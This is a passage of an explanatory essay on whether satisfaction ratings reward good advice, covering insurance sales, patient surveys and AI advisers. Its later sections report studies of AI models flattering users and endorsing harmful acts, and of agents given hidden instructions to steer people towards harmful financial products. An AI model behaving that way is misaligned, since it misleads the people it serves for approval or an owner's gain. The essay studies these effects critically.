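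The experiment doesn't fully separate the motive to please customers from the motive to earn commissions, because these agents probably agreed with customers in order to sell to them. It does suggest that if a company replaced commissions with rewards for satisfaction, customers who already wanted the right product would do better. Those who needed term insurance but believed in whole life would be no better off, and those who needed whole life but believed in term would lose the one adviser with a reason to correct them. An AI service agent scored only on ratings has the same incentive to agree with customers as an adviser rewarded for satisfaction. If its owner also rewards it for sales, it has an incentive to sell as well.

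Attempts to address commissions alone have had mixed results. From July 2010, India's insurance regulator required agents to disclose their commissions on unit-linked plans, a type of policy that ties savings to the stock market. Agents became much less likely to recommend these plans and moved customers to whole life policies, which paid higher commissions that agents still didn't have to disclose.

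Australia went further by banning conflicted pay and requiring advisers to act in the client's best interests. Both rules became compulsory in July 2013. Advisers could satisfy the duty by following set steps, such as asking about missing information and declining to advise on matters beyond their expertise. But the law as first enacted didn't require anyone advising only on general insurance, which includes home and motor policies, to put the client's interests first. The adviser who sold our homeowner a £600 bundle would have had only the weaker duties.

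The ban has not removed the problem. In 2025 ASIC reviewed advice about self-managed retirement funds. It was concerned that 27 of the client files showed harm to the client, and that in 24 of those the adviser had failed to put the client's interests first. Of the 47 files with a record that the firm had checked the advice before it went out, 33 still showed signs of a breach of the best-interests duty. An ASIC commissioner told advisers not to act as "order-takers", which suggests that some had simply given clients the fund they asked for. Advisers most likely wanted both to please clients and to make money, since a firm can earn fees from a client's fund without taking any commission.

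### When buyers find out

Consumer credit insurance covers a borrower's repayments after events such as illness or redundancy. British banks sold it as payment protection insurance and later had to repay customers tens of billions of pounds for selling it badly. Australia had similar problems on a smaller scale. In 2011, the Australian regulator ASIC reviewed 15 banks and other deposit-takers and found faults in how they sold the insurance, what they disclosed and how they monitored sales. Insurers also rejected a relatively high proportion of claims. All 15 institutions agreed to adopt ASIC's ten recommendations.

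At the sale, the buyer gets a loan and some reassurance. A self-employed borrower whose policy covers only redundancy from a job has no reason to be unhappy until they run out of work and the insurer refuses their claim. ASIC's summary gives no satisfaction figures from the time of sale, so it doesn't show that these buyers were pleased. Some of the refused claims probably came from people who had believed they were covered. Borrowers who never claimed would have had no reason to find out whether they were.

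Many investors in Trio Capital, an Australian investment firm that collapsed, had invested through self-managed retirement funds. As Kell told the advisers, a parliamentary committee was concerned that some of these investors had not known that their money was unprotected against theft and fraud, or even that they had set up a self-managed fund.

### When would ratings discourage upselling?

Advisers sometimes risk losing a sale if they give bad advice. In the Indian experiment, some auditors said they had heard about the product from another agent they were thinking of buying from, and others said they had heard about it from a friend. Mentioning a rival agent made no difference overall. But among customers who needed term insurance and believed in whole life, it made agents 10 percentage points more likely to include term in the recommendation. The threat of losing the sale apparently led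 some agents to correct a mistake they would otherwise have gone along with.

The improvement was limited because agents still mostly sold these customers whole life as well. Competition from a rival led agents to recommend term alone only when the customer both needed it and already believed it was the right product. In a separate experiment, agents were more likely to recommend the wrong product to customers who showed less knowledge. Competition and knowledge therefore improve advice, but least for the customers who most need correcting.

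An honest firm that tries to win those customers by explaining the difference faces obstacles. A customer who learns that term insurance plus a savings account beats whole life may take the savings to a bank, in which case the insurer that explained this loses most of the business. Schoar, one of the economists behind the American audit study, argued in a statement to the US Congress that when many clients are poorly informed, less scrupulous advisers can lure them away with exaggerated claims.

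Satisfaction ratings probably work much like the threat of a rival. They should discourage upsells that customers recognise as upsells, but do little against those that confirm what customers already believed and whose cost they don't notice. A customer might recognise an upsell because the agent keeps pushing after a refusal, or because an unexpected charge appears on the next bill. When an upsell confirms the customer's belief, the relief it brings may even raise the rating.

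Agent B's £600 bundle is of the second kind. If the insurer had to show the price of flood cover alone next to it, customers could see that the extras cost £450, and agent B's rating of 4.6 would probably fall. Customers might still overestimate what the extras were worth.

The timing of the reward also matters. On the Indian whole life policies, the agent's commission could reach 35% of the premium in the first year but only 7.5% in the second, so the agent lost little if the customer regretted the purchase a year later and stopped paying. A rating collected at the end of a chat is even more front-loaded, because the AI agent receives its whole score before the customer has paid a second premium.

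## Do satisfied patients get better care?

Medical researchers can compare patients' ratings with hospital admissions, deaths and experts' opinions, yet they still disagree about whether satisfied patients do better. The US government has a financial stake in the answer because it pays hospitals partly according to a family of patient surveys, the Consumer Assessment of Healthcare Providers and Systems (CAHPS). Anhang Price, Elliott and colleagues (2015), who defend the surveys and helped to develop them, report in *Should Health Care Providers be Accountable for Patients’ Care Experiences?* that patients' answers made up 30% of the performance score in one Medicare payment programme in 2014.

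### The most satisfied quarter

*The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012) is the best-known evidence against satisfaction scores. It used a national survey that follows Americans for two years, and included 51,946 adults who had visited a doctor or clinic in the past year. Patients reported how often their doctors listened carefully, explained things clearly, showed respect and spent enough time with them, and rated all their health care from 0 to 10. Fenton and colleagues combined the five answers into one score and divided the patients into quarters by score.

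In the following year, the most satisfied quarter of patients cost 8.8% more to treat than the least satisfied quarter, and their prescription drugs cost 9.1% more. Their odds of hospital admission were 12% higher, but their odds of an emergency visit were about 8% lower. The researchers had death records for 36,428 of the patients, of whom 1,396 died over an average of 3.9 years. After adjustment for age, income, insurance, smoking, illness and earlier use of health care, the most satisfied quarter died at a rate 26% higher than the least satisfied (a hazard ratio of 1.26). Because fewer than 4% of the patients died, this amounts to roughly one extra death per hundred people over four years. The 95% confidence interval for the hazard ratio ran from 1.05 to 1.53, so the true difference could be very small or twice as large.

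Fenton and colleagues suggested that patients ask for tests and drugs of little benefit, that doctors agree in order to please them, and that some of this care harms them. This would be overtreatment like that sold to agent B's customers, except that the patients request it. When the researchers excluded the sickest patients, the ratio rose to 1.44, which is evidence that the result did not come from a few very ill and very grateful people.

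But the ratios for the second and third quarters were only 1.08 and 1.02, so mortality didn't rise steadily with satisfaction. The extra care would also have to be extremely dangerous for a 9% increase in spending to produce a 26% increase in deaths.

### Deaths that care could not prevent

Friedberg, Safran and Schneider soon replied with a letter, *Satisfied to Death* (2012), which offered several methodological reasons why satisfied patients might die sooner. In *Can patients be satisfied to death?*, Hays (2015) argued that sicker patients need more information and that doctors may spend more time with them, so illness could raise both satisfaction and the risk of death. Hays also found the estimate implausible because it made a good experience of care look more dangerous than a major chronic disease.

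*Methodological Considerations When Studying the Association between Patient‐Reported Care Experiences and Mortality* (Xu, Buta and colleagues, including Hays, 2015) reanalysed the data, separating deaths that medical care can prevent from deaths that it can't, such as those from end-stage pancreatic cancer. Only 21% of the 1,287 deaths analysed were preventable. Among the rest, the hazard ratio for the most satisfied quarter of patients was again 1.26 and statistically significant. Among preventable deaths, it was 1.23 and not significant.

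These two ratios are almost the same. The second probably missed significance because it is based on only about 270 deaths, so the reanalysis doesn't show that satisfied patients were safe from preventable deaths. The pattern was just as strong for deaths that doctors could have done little to prevent, as one would expect if illness explained it. This isn't decisive, because an unnecessary operation could also hasten such a death.

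Satisfaction was also unstable. More than half of the patients moved to a different quarter of satisfaction scores within a year, and more than half of the deaths came over two years after the survey. If pleasing care were dangerous, patients who stayed in the top quarter should have fared worst. Xu and colleagues compared them with patients who stayed in the bottom quarter and found a hazard ratio of 1.09, which was not a statistically significant difference.

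Only one of the five questions, whether doctors always spent enough time with the patient, was significantly linked to mortality. Illness could easily explain that link, because doctors presumably give more time to patients who are seriously ill.

### More patients, and a stranger result

Several of the original researchers studied the question again with a larger sample. *Patient Satisfaction with Clinicians and Short-Term Mortality in a US National Sample* (Jerant, Fiscella and colleagues, 2019) followed 92,952 adults, 907 of whom died during their two years in the survey. The shorter period left less time for satisfaction to change.

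When the researchers adjusted only for demographic factors such as age, sex, income and education, they found no association between satisfaction and mortality. The most satisfied quarter of patients had an odds ratio for death of 0.91 compared with the least satisfied quarter, with a confidence interval from 0.73 to 1.14. (When deaths are this rare, an odds ratio is close to a ratio of risks.) When they also adjusted for patients' own reports of their physical and mental health, mortality rose steadily with satisfaction, with odds ratios of 1.28, 1.43 and 1.57 for the second, third and most satisfied quarters. Adding smoking, chronic diseases and use of health care left the top ratio almost unchanged at 1.59.

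Jerant and colleagues argue against the criticism that satisfied patients were sicker. If they had been, adjusting for health should have weakened the association, but the association appeared only after the adjustment. The most satisfied patients also reported better health than the others. This is a good reply to the simplest version of the criticism, but it depends on people with different temperaments describing their health in the same way.

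Suppose cheerful people rate their doctors highly and gloomy people don't. Each group contains 1,000 fit people, of whom 1% die, and 1,000 frail people, of whom 3% die. Half of the frail cheerful people call their health good, and half of the fit gloomy people call theirs poor. Everyone else describes their health accurately.

| Group | Deaths among those who report good health | Deaths among those who report poor health | All deaths |
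|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful, satisfied with doctor | 25 of 1,500 (1.7%) | 15 of 500 (3.0%) | 40 of 2,000 (2.0%) |
| Gloomy, dissatisfied with doctor | 5 of 500 (1.0%) | 35 of 1,500 (2.3%) | 40 of 2,000 (2.0%) |

Satisfied and dissatisfied patients can die at the same rate when their doctors treat them the same way. Even then, a researcher who compares patients with the same self-reported health can find that the satisfied ones die more often. Jerant and colleagues found this pattern. Satisfaction was not associated with death until they adjusted for health, and then the association was strong.

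Nobody has shown that this explanation is right. It fits the finding that patients with better mental health scores were more satisfied, and Fenton and colleagues acknowledged that some people may tend to be satisfied whatever their doctor does. However, the association remained after the final adjustment, which included prescriptions and hospital stays, and these should depend less on mood. But that adjustment still included the self-reports, so any distortion from them would have remained too.

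The association also appeared only in women. Women generally had about half the odds of dying that men had, but this advantage disappeared among the most satisfied patients. Jerant and colleagues suggest that women may receive more unnecessary care because they use more care overall. The researchers had not predicted the difference and found it while testing several characteristics, so they treat it cautiously.

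Neither study could establish that pleasing patients increases their risk of death. The researchers did not know which treatments patients had asked for, whether doctors had agreed in order to please them, or whether those treatments had contributed to any death. They also did not randomly assign patients to more or less accommodating doctors, so an unmeasured difference between satisfied and dissatisfied patients could plausibly explain the results.

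### Do doctors earn better ratings with unnecessary care?

Sanghavi, McWilliams and colleagues (2021) tested one part of Fenton's explanation in *Association of Low-Value Care Exposure With Health Care Experience Ratings*. They measured how much care of little medical value the patients of 100,743 US primary care practitioners received. This care included prostate cancer tests for men aged 75 or over and early scans for ordinary back pain.

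The researchers took treatment data from insurance claims and ratings from a separate survey. Very few patients appeared in both, so people who liked doctors and also sought a lot of treatment could not create a link between ratings and treatment. The researchers divided the practitioners into ten groups, from least to most low-value care. On a 10-point scale, no two groups differed by more than 0.058 points on any measure except waiting time. Practitioners whose patients received the most low-value care scored 0.448 points lower on waiting time than those whose patients received the least.

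This is stronger evidence about doctors' incentives than either mortality study. A doctor in this sample apparently would not have earned better ratings by providing wasteful care. But the study compares averages across each doctor's patients, and much unnecessary care is care that no patient asked for, so the results don't show how one patient reacts when a doctor refuses a request.

### Where better ratings go with safer care

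Unlike Fenton's mortality result, most research links better patient experience to better care. Doyle and colleagues (2013), in *A systematic review of evidence on the links between patient experience*, reviewed 55 studies from hospitals and primary care. They found that better experience was associated with safer and more effective care more often than they found no link. Patients with better experiences were also more likely to take their medication and use preventive care. Anhang Price, Elliott and colleagues (2014) reached similar conclusions in *Examining the Role of Patient Experience Surveys in Measuring Health Care Quality*.

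Some studies link better patient experiences to lower mortality. *Towards a Quality Care Climate Perspective* (Addo, Mykletun and Olsen, 2026) reviewed 220 studies of hospital inpatients, including one by Sacks and colleagues in which hospitals with higher satisfaction had lower 30-day mortality. *Racial and ethnic disparities in self-reported general and mental health status*, a study of colorectal cancer survivors, cites lung cancer research in which White, Hispanic and Asian patients who had better experiences with specialists had a lower risk of death.

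The review by Addo and colleagues deserves somewhat less weight because it counts satisfaction and patients' own perceptions of safety as outcomes. A study that links better experiences to higher satisfaction may only be comparing one opinion with another. In one exception among the review's objective results, hospitals that performed more operations had more complications and readmissions but tended to get higher satisfaction scores.

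*Evidence on the links between patient experience and safety* (King, Ainley and colleagues, 2026) looked only at safety, and its findings were more mixed. Of 30 studies, 7 consistently linked better experience with better safety, 6 found no link, and 17 had mixed results. None found that worse experience went with better safety. The reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence as very low, and they work for a charity that provides patient-experience surveys. All 30 studies were of hospital or specialist care, whereas Fenton's sample covered anyone who had visited a doctor, so the findings don't directly contradict each other.

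Many of these links probably exist because patients notice when something goes wrong. In one study that King and colleagues describe, patients who had an adverse event in hospital rated their doctors, nurses and overall care lower. In *Relationship between patient reported experience (PREMs) and patient reported outcomes (PROMs)*, Black, Varaganum and Hutchings (2014) found strong links between poor experience and complications after hip, knee and hernia operations. An infected wound is painful and appears within days, so it is much easier to notice than a missing flood clause.

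Other results suggest that patients' ratings also reflect problems they can't observe directly. Patients were less likely to rate a hospital highly when more of its nurses gave it a failing grade for safety. They had presumably never seen those grades, but they may have noticed understaffed wards or nurses who didn't come when called. Similarly, reviews of the German repair shops predicted honest billing even though they were mostly about friendliness.

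### When the doctor refuses

Jerant, Fenton and others also studied patients' requests directly. I.M. Matters (2017), a publication of the American College of Physicians, reports that patients made at least one request in 68% of 1,319 visits and that clinicians granted 85% of the 1,691 requests.

Patients were less satisfied when clinicians refused their requests. According to The Hospitalist, satisfaction was about 20 percentile points lower after a refused referral or new medicine, 11 points lower after refused pain medication and 9 points lower after a refused laboratory test. A 20-point drop would move a patient from the middle of the satisfaction ranking to about the 30th percentile. The researchers adjusted for personality, health and worry about health, which makes temperament a less likely explanation. But some of the dissatisfaction may have been deserved, since refusing a referral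 that a patient needs is bad care.

These drops are compatible with Sanghavi and colleagues' findings. Clinicians refused only 250 requests, so even a large drop after each refusal would lower a doctor's average only modestly. The drop could still matter to a doctor deciding how to respond to a patient's request.

Doctors can also refuse a requested treatment without losing the patient's goodwill. Anhang Price and colleagues list several methods that have worked in studies, such as discussing why the patient wants the treatment, proposing an alternative, and offering to reconsider if the illness gets worse. These methods take time and require the doctor to find out what the patient actually wants.

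### Antibiotics and five stars

Coughs and colds are a useful test because most are viral, and antibiotics don't work against viruses. *Association Between Antibiotic Receipt and Provider Rating Within a National Telemedicine Practice* (Kambam, Salehian and colleagues, 2024) studied video visits by adults diagnosed with bronchitis or an upper respiratory infection. It excluded patients with another condition that might have justified an antibiotic. Patients rated the clinician in the app immediately after the visit, much as they might rate an AI agent that gave them health advice. The sample contained 47,695 rated visits, about 70% of those eligible.

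| What the patient received | Share of visits rated five stars | Average rating, calculated from the published counts | Adjusted odds of five stars, compared with no prescription |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prescription | 92.4% | 4.83 | 1.00 |
| Another prescription, such as a cough medicine or nasal spray | 95.6% | 4.93 | 1.55 |
| Antibiotic | 97.7% | 4.97 | 2.56 |

Each extra minute of a visit also raised the odds of a five-star rating by about 3%. At that rate, a clinician who prescribed nothing would have to extend the visit by roughly half an hour to match the odds that came with an antibiotic, and the average visit lasted 9.2 minutes. Prescribing something other than an antibiotic closed nearly half of the gap between prescribing nothing and prescribing an antibiotic.

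Kambam and colleagues question whether such small differences mean much when over 92% of patients in every group gave five stars. The differences probably don't matter much to a patient choosing a doctor, but a clinician might well notice that visits without a prescription made up 23% of the sample and received 67% of the one-star ratings. A company comparing two versions of an agent over thousands of visits could also detect a difference of 0.14 stars, and would choose the version that prescribed more.

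The clinicians in the study had been trained in when to prescribe antibiotics and how to explain a refusal. Their antibiotic rate was almost 75% below published telemedicine rates for upper respiratory infections and 50% below for bronchitis, and their ratings were higher than those in earlier studies. A practice can evidently prescribe far fewer antibiotics and keep its patients happy, even though individual clinicians still get slightly better ratings when they prescribe them.

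*Are Patient Views about Antibiotics Related to Clinician Perceptions, Management and Outcome?* (Coenen, Francis and colleagues, 2013) studied 2,690 adults with an acute cough in 13 European countries. About 41% had hoped for antibiotics, and 54% received them. Of those who answered the satisfaction question, 95% were satisfied. Going without antibiotics was linked to lower satisfaction only among patients who had hoped for them (odds ratio 0.39). Patients recovered at about the same speed with or without antibiotics, so faster recovery does not explain the difference in satisfaction.

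The doctors often misjudged which patients hoped for antibiotics. They identified about half of those who did, and wrongly thought that 18% of the others wanted them too. Yet a doctor's belief that the patient wanted antibiotics raised the odds of a prescription twelvefold, far more than the patient's actual hopes did. Some doctors who were trying to please their patients therefore probably prescribed a drug that the patients neither needed nor wanted.

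Katz, Spencer and colleagues (2021), in *Patient and Provider Perspectives on Pediatric Telemedicine During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, found no link between antibiotics and parents' ratings. Parents at a community practice in Tennessee gave in-person visits an average score of 93.4 out of 100 whether or not the child received an antibiotic. The researchers suggest that earlier studies may have found a link because they covered telemedicine providers who had no existing relationship with their patients. However, only about 5% of parents replied, and only 14 of their visits involved an antibiotic, so the study could easily have missed a difference as small as the one in the telemedicine data.

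### The pain questions

US hospital surveys used to ask patients how well staff had managed their pain. During the opioid crisis, critics worried that hospitals were prescribing opioids to improve their scores. Medicare stopped counting the pain answers towards hospital payments starting in fiscal year 2018 and removed the last pain questions from the survey in 2019.

Later evidence supports part of the concern. The 11-point drop after doctors refused pain medication shows that saying no may lower patient satisfaction, although the drop was about half as large as when they refused other new medicines. But those were clinic patients, not hospital inpatients, and a drop in satisfaction doesn't show that doctors prescribed more opioids because of it. In 2015, Anhang Price and colleagues knew of no published evidence that providers got higher CAHPS scores by giving inappropriate care.

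Dropping the questions also removed information about patient safety. In one hospital study that King and colleagues reviewed, patients' answers about whether staff had controlled their pain, and whether they always got help when they needed it, correlated with the rate of safety incidents, but their answers about whether staff had explained medicines and discharge plans did not. The pain question may have encouraged some prescribing, but it may also have shown which hospitals neglected their patients.

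### Which questions track care

Survey developers prefer specific questions, such as whether the doctor listened carefully, to general ones about satisfaction. The review by King and colleagues gives this preference some support but doesn't prove that specific questions are better. Of the 16 studies that used only an overall measure, 6 found no link with safety, while all 14 that also measured particular aspects of care found at least one. But a study with more questions has more chances to find a link, and only 2 of those 14 found a consistent one, compared with 5 of the 16.

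Whether patients witnessed what they are rating seems to matter more. They can report reliably on whether a nurse came, whether their pain stopped and how long they waited. Waiting time was also the only rating that clearly distinguished between practices in Sanghavi's study. A star rating given minutes after the visit mostly reflects how the patient feels about the result, including whether they got what they came for.

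Patients are the best judges of whether they felt heard, but a refusal can affect how they answer questions about communication. Jerant's study of patient requests measured satisfaction with six CAHPS questions rather than a star rating, and scores still fell when clinicians refused a request.

Patients also cannot tell whether a clear explanation was correct. If the insurer asked agent A's customers whether the agent had listened, shown respect and explained their cover clearly, most would honestly say yes, even if the agent had wrongly told them they were covered.

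## Do people notice when an AI agent advises them badly?

Researchers who study doctors and human advisers usually have to judge the quality of the advice afterwards, from client files or insurance claims. With an AI adviser, they can know the quality beforehand, either by building one version that advises well and another that advises badly or by collecting answers that experts have already graded. They then ask people what they think of each. In the experiments below, nobody trained a model on the ratings, so the results show only what people reward and overlook.

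### One financial adviser with two personalities

In *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025) recruited 64 people at a university to discuss investments with an AI adviser, and 60 of them gave usable data. The adviser ran on Llama-3.1 8B, a small open model that Meta released in July 2024. The sessions took place that October and November.

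Each participant played a fictional investor that a financial expert had helped design. One investor wanted well-established companies and regular dividends, another liked fast-growing healthcare firms, and a third looked for undervalued companies and could tolerate short-term swings. Participants read a short narrative that implied three preferences without listing them. The adviser first interviewed them to discover those preferences, then discussed four stocks, one at a time. Afterwards, participants ranked the stocks by how much they wanted to invest in each and rated seven statements about the adviser on a scale from 1 to 7.

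The expert had already produced a correct ranking by giving each stock a point for every preference it satisfied. The researchers compared each participant's ranking with this one using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when the orders are identical, −1 when they are reversed, and around 0 when they are unrelated. For four stocks without ties, it equals 1 − Σd²/10, where d is the difference between a stock's two positions, so a participant who swapped only the top two would score 0.8. The score measures how well the ranking fits the preferences, not investment returns. It measures the advice only indirectly, through the participant's decision, so misunderstanding good advice would also lower it.

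Thirty-one of the participants used two versions of the adviser, in random order. The researchers had instructed one to be extroverted, agreeable and open, and the other to be conscientious and somewhat anxious. Each was low in the traits the other was high in, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of extroversion.

| Measure | Conscientious adviser | Extroverted adviser | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
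| Match with the expert's ranking | 0.26 | 0.12 | none reported |
| "I am willing to use this advisor" | 4.89 | 5.46 | 0.005 |
| Content to rely on the adviser (emotional trust) | 5.04 | 5.15 | 0.60 |
| Emotional trust, where both interviews had gone well | 4.71 | 5.24 | 0.034 |
| Overall satisfaction | 5.27 | 5.58 | 0.18 |

Participants made worse choices with the extroverted adviser but were more willing to use it again. The second result is fairly solid, since it would remain significant after correcting for the seven questions asked. The evidence that they trusted the extroverted adviser more is weaker, because the difference appears only among people whose preferences both advisers had captured reasonably well and would not remain significant after the same correction. Takayanagi and colleagues also write that users were more satisfied with the extroverted adviser, but a gap of that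 size could easily be due to chance. They don't report a test of the difference in advice quality, and even the better score, 0.26, is a poor match. The safest reading is that participants did not rate the conscientious adviser more highly for whatever extra help it gave.

The advisers' language is a likely explanation. The extroverted adviser used more positive words, and the conscientious one used more negative and uncertain words. The researchers read the conversations and saw that the extroverted adviser focused on a stock's attractions and passed over serious drawbacks. Seven of the 31 participants described the extroverted adviser as clear, assertive and cheerful, and the conscientious one as analytical but less confident. The clients in ASIC's study had also judged human advisers by their confidence.

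The other 29 participants compared an adviser that received the results of the interview with one that didn't. The adviser with the results matched the expert's ranking more closely (0.31 against 0.11) and scored higher for providing the necessary financial knowledge (5.97 against 5.52, p = 0.026). It also scored higher for satisfaction (5.69 against 5.35), though that difference could be chance. But participants gave the two advisers almost identical scores, 5.72 and 5.76, for understanding their needs. They had gone through the same kind of interview with both and had no reason to suspect that one adviser never received their answers.

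An interview that went wrong was worse than no interview. For the third investor, who sought undervalued companies, the AI advisers captured only 53% of the preferences on average, compared with 89% for a human expert. Some participants confused growth stocks with value stocks, and sometimes the model invented a preference. When the interview captured half or fewer of the preferences, the rankings by participants using the personalised adviser tended slightly towards the reverse of the correct order, with a correlation of −0.23.

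These participants were role-playing and had no money at stake. A real investor might check the advice more carefully, but one who can't tell a growth stock from a value stock couldn't check much of it.

### Being told you were right

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how common sycophancy is in personal advice and how people respond to it.

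The researchers gave three sets of prompts to 11 models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o (2024) and others from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral. They measured how often answers that took a clear position endorsed what the user had done or planned to do. On ordinary requests for advice, people endorsed the user 39% of the time, and the models did so far more often. The second set was 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had decided that every one of these posters had, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. The models also endorsed 47% of statements describing harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

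Cheng and colleagues summarise this as models affirming users 49% more often than people do. The figure appears to be a gap in percentage points, because it is close to the average of the gaps on the three sets (48, 51 and 47). A ratio cannot be calculated for the Reddit posts, because the human rate there was zero by design.

Three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States then tested the effects. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the Reddit forum and read an answer that either endorsed their behaviour or agreed with the forum that they were wrong. In the third, 800 participants described a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a model over eight turns.

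In the live chats, people who had talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves as more in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale. They were also half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes. Across the three experiments, participants rated the sycophantic answers 9% to 15% higher in quality. They also trusted the sycophantic model more, and in the live chats they were 13% more inclined to return to it.

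Few participants seem to have recognised the flattery. They often called the sycophantic model "objective", "fair" or "honest", and its effect was stronger on those who saw it as objective. Whether its tone was warm or neutral made no difference to how convinced participants were that they were right. Telling them that the answer came from an AI made no difference to this either, although they trusted the answer less when they believed an AI had written it. General scepticism about chatbots may therefore do little to protect customers from the effects of flattery.

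The live chats are the most realistic part of the work, but nobody knew what good advice would have been in them. Some participants may have been in the right, and a model that disapproved of them would have deserved its lower rating. The imagined disputes at least have a verdict from many readers to compare the advice against.

How much of this applies to a bank or a clinic is less clear. A customer who asks whether a policy covers floods would like to hear yes, but a no is not a judgement on their character, so the pleasure of agreement may be smaller. The comparison is closer when customers have already made up their minds, as with an investor set on cashing in a pension or a patient convinced that a cough needs antibiotics. It is also closer when the truth is embarrassing, as it can be with debt. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues measured intentions and did not involve financial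 loss or illness.

Their experiments also compared endorsement with disapproval, but a company's agent will seldom express either so openly. The researchers had considered a neutral version but found that people often took neutral answers as approval. If bank customers do the same, an agent that carries out a foolish instruction without comment will seem to have endorsed it. The effect probably runs in the same direction for service agents, but its size has to be measured with them.

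### Lay readers and medical answers

Medical advice is easier to grade than advice about quarrels. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (*People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, 2024) collected 150 patient questions and doctors' replies from an online health service, then had GPT-3, a model from 2020, answer the same questions. Four physicians judged whether each AI answer was accurate, and their combined scores put 56% of the answers in a high-accuracy group and 44% in a low-accuracy group.

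In the main experiment, 96 lay readers each saw ten questions with answers, without knowing who had written the answers. They called 95% of the high-accuracy AI answers valid, 87% of the low-accuracy AI answers and 81% of the doctors' answers. They also rated how complete and satisfying the answers were on a five-point scale, giving averages of 4.03, 3.77 and 3.55 respectively. They were about equally willing to follow the advice in all three kinds of answers.

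Readers were about a quarter of a point more satisfied with the accurate AI answers than with the inaccurate ones. The gap between the inaccurate AI answers and the doctors' replies was almost as large, at 0.22. Shekar and colleagues report only one significant difference in satisfaction, between the doctors' replies and the accurate AI answers. Readers found the doctors' replies harder to understand, which probably explains part of their lower scores. Some of the published examples are curt and full of typing errors.

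The accuracy labels are also less reliable than they sound. An answer could be labeled low-accuracy with one "yes" and three "maybes", so the low-accuracy group included answers that no physician had called wrong. The physicians also knew they were grading AI answers. In a later check, physicians who knew the source rated AI answers well below doctors' answers, while the ratings from physicians who didn't know showed no significant difference in accuracy. Some "low-accuracy" answers may therefore have been good, in which case the lay readers would seem less gullible than the paper's title implies.

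Hiding the source also matters because people in experiments said they would follow a chatbot's advice less readily than a physician's, according to *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review of research on health chatbots. But the reviewers note that this evidence, too, rests largely on what people intend to do, and that few researchers have observed whether patients follow the advice.

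### Choosing what care to seek

The largest of the health experiments measured decisions instead of opinions. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 British adults medical scenarios written by doctors. They asked the participants which conditions they had in mind and what they would do, on a scale from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. Between August and October 2024, about three-quarters of the participants, chosen at random, consulted GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all models from that year. The rest used their normal sources at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website.

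The models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time when they received the full scenarios directly. People who consulted the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in less than 44.2%. They did worse than the control group at naming a relevant condition and no better at choosing the level of care.

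Some of the loss happened before the models gave any advice, as 16 of 30 sampled conversations began with a message that left out important symptoms. But the models mentioned a relevant condition in about two-thirds of conversations or more, and participants often failed to pick it out. On average a model suggested 2.2 conditions, of which 34% were correct, compared with 39% of the conditions participants finally listed. Participants were therefore only slightly better at choosing among the model's suggestions than random picking would have been.

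Two participants sent the model nearly the same description of a bleed around the brain. It told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Each saw only one answer and would have had little reason to doubt it. One participant justified a decision by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Others caught errors and steered the conversation away from them, but Bean and colleagues don't report how often this happened.

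In *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025) interviewed people about symptom apps and language models. Users tended to let the technology gather and analyse information, then combined it and made the final decision themselves. If Bean's participants are typical, many users do their part badly.

Researchers have tested newer models on such decisions, but without patients in the conversation. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* evaluated a consumer product that OpenAI launched in January 2026, using 960 answers to variations on 60 cases written by clinicians. The product recognised classic emergencies such as strokes, but it recommended too little care in 52% of all emergencies. For example, it told patients with a dangerous complication of diabetes to see someone within a day or two. In borderline cases, its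 advice also shifted, usually towards less urgent care, when the message said that family or friends thought the symptoms were minor. A patient who wanted reassurance might have been pleased with such an answer.

A reply, *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), attributes part of the failure to how the test questions were written. In its experiments, which included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, triage improved when the messages read more like a patient's. That is encouraging about the models, but Bean and colleagues had also found that models did well alone, and their participants still chose badly. When they replaced the participants with simulated patients, the simulated patients did better than the real ones, and their scores on naming conditions were unrelated to the real scores. Good results from tests without people are therefore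 weak evidence about what patients will do.

### Agents with something to sell

An agent can also give bad advice because its owner wants it to. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 233 people. Half of the scenarios were financial and half emotional, and each offered one good option and three harmful ones. In the financial scenarios, the harmful options were a product that didn't exist, one that was more than the person needed, and one designed to make the buyer dependent on it. Participants rated the options before and after talking to an agent.

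Some participants talked with a neutral agent that tried to benefit them, others with a manipulative agent that had a hidden instruction to promote a harmful option, and a third group with an agent that had the same instruction and a list of psychological tactics. In the financial scenarios, the manipulative agent moved people to a harmful option in about 61% of cases. The neutral agent did so in 28% of cases according to the paper's results, or 36% according to its abstract. Only 5% of decisions moved to the best option after people talked with the manipulative agent, compared with 32% for the neutral one.

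Of the people who used the manipulative financial agent, 87% called it helpful, compared with 97.5% for the neutral agent, so satisfaction tracked quality only weakly. If a company ran both agents for equal numbers of customers, a randomly chosen "helpful" rating would have a 47% chance of coming from the manipulative agent, close to the 50% chance for any rating. An "unhelpful" rating would be much more informative, since 84% of those would come from the manipulative agent. But each group had only about 39 people, so the 84% is based on roughly five unhelpful ratings for the manipulative agent and one for the neutral agent.

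Without being prompted, 13% of people who used the manipulative financial agent said they had noticed signs of an ulterior motive, as did 29% of those whose agent also used psychological tactics. The tactics made the agent no more effective at changing decisions, and fewer people (79%) called it helpful. Ratings might therefore discourage obvious manipulation but not subtler forms. The scenarios were hypothetical, and the study appeared in February 2025, so the agents must have run on a model from 2024 or very early 2025.

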